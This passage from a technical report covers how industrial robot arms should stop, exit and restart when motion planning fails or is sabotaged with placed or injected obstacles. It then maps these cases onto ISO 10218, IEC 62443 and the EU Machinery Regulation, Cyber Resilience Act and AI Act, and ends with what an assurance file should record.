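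The arm may still drop the part, so the route it takes also matters. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) scores trajectories by the cost of the motion and the harm a dropped object could do. Of four candidate trajectories, the safest had a safety cost of 0.236 and a motion cost of 1.958. The one with the lowest motion cost, 1.280, had a safety cost of about 0.43. With equal weights, that trajectory has the lower total cost, but the safest one is better if the owner gives safety at least 3.5 times as much weight as motion. According to the paper, its probability model needs refinement because real failures are complex.

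The response must be different when the arm has pinned a person. OSHA describes an accident in which a robot trapped a worker against a post, and an OSHA presentation describes a robot that completed its automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. An arm in contact with a person should therefore not finish its movement or go to a set-down surface. Cutting the power may not free the person, because the brakes can lock the arm in place. Workers need a way to release the brakes or push the arm back, and they need to practise using it. They may have to support the arm first so that it doesn't drop when the brakes release.

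Exit movements can create new risks, so how the arm stops must depend on why it is stopping. After a planning timeout, the arm can make a category 2 stop and then move to its exit state. If a person is too close, the separation monitor should override the exit movement. If the controller is faulty, the arm may have to lose power at once, so the gripper should be able to hold its load without power.

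Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by choosing random points at which to withdraw the robot's permission to act, then comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. The test should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. For a cell at risk of planning attacks, an assessor can make the planner time out at the same points and repeat some trials with the reserved surface blocked.

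### Restarting without encouraging shortcuts

A stopped robot can be most dangerous when it starts again. In another accident that OSHA describes, a worker cleaned a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the robot struck the worker. Clearing a box away from a blocked arm can also restart the arm, as in the example cell described earlier.

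Omron's *Collaborative Robots Speed and Separation* tells designers to decide when the robot may restart automatically and when someone has to reset it. Automatic restart is reasonable after a person walks past the arm, if the sensors cover every place where someone could still be standing. After a planning failure that brings a worker into the cell, a manual reset is safer. The reset button should be outside the arm's reach, in a spot where the person pressing it can see the whole cell clearly. Pressing it should only allow a restart, and a separate action should be needed to start the motion.

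Before the arm moves again, the software should take a new picture of the scene and replan from the arm's actual posture, because the old path may now run through a tool that the worker left behind. The first movement should also be slow, so that the arm can stop in a shorter distance if the new scene model is wrong.

OSHA lists time pressure as a source of accidents because workers in a hurry can skip steps or overlook a colleague. An adversary can create that pressure by causing repeated stops. If a proper restart takes five minutes and a shortcut that bypasses the safeguard takes 30 seconds, workers can save 45 minutes over ten stops in a shift by taking the shortcut. Cutting the proper restart to one minute reduces that saving to five minutes.

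Better information can provide much of that time. The control screen can show which object blocked the arm, where the arm will move next and which check is still failing. Restarting from the exit state also saves workers from repeating the whole job. If the same cell stops several times in an hour, the software should keep it stopped and alert a supervisor to investigate, since further resets could be helping an attacker wear out the brakes and frustrate the workers.

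## What safety standards and law require

Machinery safety rules mainly aim to prevent injury. They are strict about an arm that could restart while a worker is reaching into its path, but have few requirements for an arm that stands still. Newer cybersecurity rules also protect production, although most of them don't apply yet.

Laws bind whoever makes, sells or installs a robot, while standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Many companies follow standards anyway, because doing so is usually the easiest way to show that a machine complies with the law.

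### Standards for robots and their networks

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and treats the robot as "partly completed machinery" (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers complete robot cells (ISO, 2025) and is for integrators, the companies that combine an arm with a gripper, sensors, software and guards. A manufacturer can't know where the fixtures will stand in each customer's cell, so it makes sense for the integrator to test the planner against obstacles.

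Both parts cover risk assessment, stopping and unexpected start-up. Part 1 also has a clause on singularities and a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance. Part 2 has mandatory rules for the distance between a moving arm and a person. Neither part has a clause on motion planning, so a cell can meet the standard even if no one has measured its planning success rate.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity, but Part 1 covers it only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". This wording suggests that the standard does not cover attacks that stop production without endangering anyone. The robot maker Mitsubishi Electric describes the new requirement as protection against unauthorised access, tampering and network attacks, and points to IEC 62443 for specific measures. Part 1's scope excludes robots made before its publication, so an older arm may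 have none of these protections.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for owners, integrators and suppliers. The owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between zones, called conduits. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse and level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means. Levels 3 and 4 protect against attackers with specialist skills, who have more resources at level 4.

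In the example cell, the camera, planner and arm controller could form one zone. If the conduit from the factory network carried only authenticated job commands, an intruder on that network could no longer add phantom obstacles to the map. The series also covers the availability of the control system, so it is relevant even to attacks that only stop production. The series offers little protection against physical obstacles, such as a real box on the bench.

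In the United States, the standard R15.06 follows ISO 10218, according to the testing company Intertek. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and isolating power before maintenance. China's GB 11291 standards are based on earlier editions of ISO 10218, so a robot that meets the 2025 edition doesn't necessarily meet China's requirements.

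### When the European rules start to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network, and the AI Act regulates AI systems. The table shows the dates that matter for a robot cell, as of December 2026.

| Date | What applies |
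|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Most of the Machinery Regulation, including its security requirements |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main product requirements |
| 2 August 2028, at the latest | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

Machinery sold before 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. Some sources, including a report by Cyprus News Agency (2026), still give 14 January, the date before an official correction.

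Industry groups have tried to delay the Machinery Regulation's security requirements until December 2027. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* summarises their argument that the relevant standards will arrive too late and that manufacturers would have to do similar work twice under two laws. They put the cost at more than one million euros per machine platform. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay, arguing that the dangers of remote access were not new and that companies that had not yet prepared would not do so with more time.

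According to CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*, the European Commission did not commit to postponing the security requirements. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, doesn't postpone them either. Manufacturers should therefore plan for January 2027.

Integrators also can't assume that meeting ISO 10218 is enough. An annex in CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the European version of Part 2, relates the standard to the 2006 directive, not to the new Regulation, so integrators should check the new security requirements separately.

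### What a manufacturer must show

Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the machine's manufacturer. A factory that buys an arm and builds a cell around it can therefore have the same duties as a commercial integrator.

The manufacturer must identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe injuries could be, and reduce the risks in a fixed order: first by removing the hazard through design, then with guards and other protective measures, and last with warnings and training. If an arm could restart while someone is clearing a box, the manufacturer cannot rely on a warning sign when a restart control would prevent the accident.

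Two requirements deal with attacks. Under the first, connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, authorised or not.

The second requirement is that control systems withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The Regulation doesn't define which attempts are foreseeable. False messages on an unprotected factory network probably qualify, since researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on real robots. It is less clear whether a small workshop must expect someone to aim a projector at its depth camera, or whether an employee counts as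 a third party. The second question matters because an insider is the most likely person to place objects by hand.

The same text matters for humanoids and other balancing robots, which can fall when they lose power. It requires machinery to be stable enough not to overturn and emergency stops to work "without creating additional risks". A separate ISO standard for industrial robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1, was still a draft in 2025, so buyers should check its current status.

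The Cyber Resilience Act covers more than injury. It requires manufacturers to protect a product's data, commands and settings from unauthorised changes, and its essential functions from denial-of-service attacks. These duties cover products sold from December 2027, so they won't require anyone to improve a cell that is already running.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The French workplace-safety body EUROGIP points out that how well this works will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

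These requirements will cover AI systems that serve as safety components, if the product also needs an independent assessment. A component can qualify because its purpose is to prevent harm, or because its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A learned model that detects people and stops the arm would probably qualify, but a VLA that only moves parts while a separate safety controller monitors it probably would not.

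### Three attacks under the European rules

The table applies the two laws to a cell sold after both are fully in force.

| Case | Machinery Regulation, if someone could be hurt | Machinery Regulation, if only production stops | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box placed by hand | Clearly covers an unsafe restart, and arguably the sabotage | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| A false obstacle injected into the map | Clearly covers it | Leaves it out | Clearly covers it |
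| A VLA that freezes | Clearly covers a dropped load, and arguably the freeze | Leaves it out | Clearly covers tampering with the camera feed, but not a spontaneous freeze |

The middle column follows from the Machinery Regulation's definition of a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", which does not cover lost output.

A box placed by hand doesn't connect to the robot, and it doesn't corrupt the robot's data, because the camera correctly reports a real object. The rule on malicious attempts covers "external influences" on the control system, so it could still apply, but only if the box creates a danger. The restart rule applies more clearly, because it lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself only if this "does not lead to a hazardous situation", whatever caused the stop. The manufacturer must also provide a safe way to free moving parts where a blockage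 is likely, but that rule seems to be meant for mechanical jams, and an arm whose planner finds no path isn't jammed.

If a false obstacle injected into the map could make the arm drop a part or bring a worker into its path, the rules on connected devices and malicious attempts both apply. Whether the map needs protection from corruption depends on the cell's design. If a separate safety controller protects people using its own sensors, the manufacturer can argue that the map is not critical for safety. This question doesn't arise under the Cyber Resilience Act, which protects the map from unauthorised changes even when the only harm is lost production. A phantom object made of light is a harder case under both laws, because nobody has altered the data after the sensor measured it.

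If a VLA freezes while the arm's gripper is empty, it may endanger nobody. If the arm is holding a part, the Regulation requires that no piece held by the machine "shall fall or be ejected", whatever caused the freeze. The Regulation also requires that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". This arguably covers a learned policy, although its errors come from training and not from a faulty rule that an engineer could identify.

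Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" are subject to extra rules, but it is unclear whether these cover a VLA whose weights stay fixed after installation. Industry groups have asked the Commission to clarify related wording, according to IBF Solutions. If the rules do apply, the robot must not act outside its "defined task and movement space". An arm that has stopped moving meets this requirement, so even these rules would not require it to finish its job.

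### What to keep in an assurance file

An assurance file collects the evidence that a robot cell is safe and works reliably. European law already requires technical documentation for machinery, and the manufacturer can include planning test results in that documentation. In the table, "law" means the Machinery Regulation and "standard" means ISO 10218.

| Item | What to record | Status |
|---|---|---|
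| Risk assessment | Intended use, foreseeable misuse, hazards and the protection chosen for each | Required by law |
| Threat model | Who could place objects, deceive sensors, alter messages or tamper with a model, and the harm that could follow | Required by law for foreseeable attacks that could injure someone, though not in this form; otherwise good practice |
| Obstacle tests | Saved scenes, planner version and settings, time budget, attempts and successes | Good practice |
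| Stopping tests | Stopping time and distance, including with the heaviest load | Required by the standard |
| Exit tests | What the arm does when planning fails at different points in the job | Good practice, unless the risk assessment relies on the exit |
| Software record | Safety software versions and evidence of changes, with a log kept for five years after each upload | Required by law |
| Retest conditions | Changes that trigger a new assessment or a new test | Partly required by law |

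An entry for an obstacle test needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For example, it might record that a planner with a five-second time limit succeeded in 294 of 300 attempts with no added boxes, 285 with five randomly placed boxes and none with five boxes at chosen positions. It should include the box positions, the random seeds and the method used to choose the positions. It should also state whether anyone proved the task impossible, since 300 failures alone don't show that.

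A planning result matters more if the safety argument depends on it. For example, if the risk assessment relies on the arm always being able to carry a hot part to a reserved surface, the file has to show that it can, including when objects block the usual route.

The law requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which can be physical or digital. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

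Replacing a classical planner with a VLA could meet this definition if the cell then needed a new scanner connected to its safety controller. Moving a fixture or installing a routine planner update usually would not, even though either could make the arm much easier to block. The owner should therefore set stricter conditions than the law does and repeat the obstacle tests after any change to:

- the planner, its collision checker, its time budget or its safety margins
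- the weights of a learned model
- the camera's position or the software that builds the scene model
- the arm, the gripper or the shape of the parts
- the fixtures, guards or other fixed objects within the arm's reach

After a small software update, the owner can start by rerunning the saved scenes. If success with no added boxes drops from 294 to 270 of 300 attempts, the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the owner should find the cause before using the update in production. If the results on the saved scenes are no worse, the owner still needs to search for new box positions.
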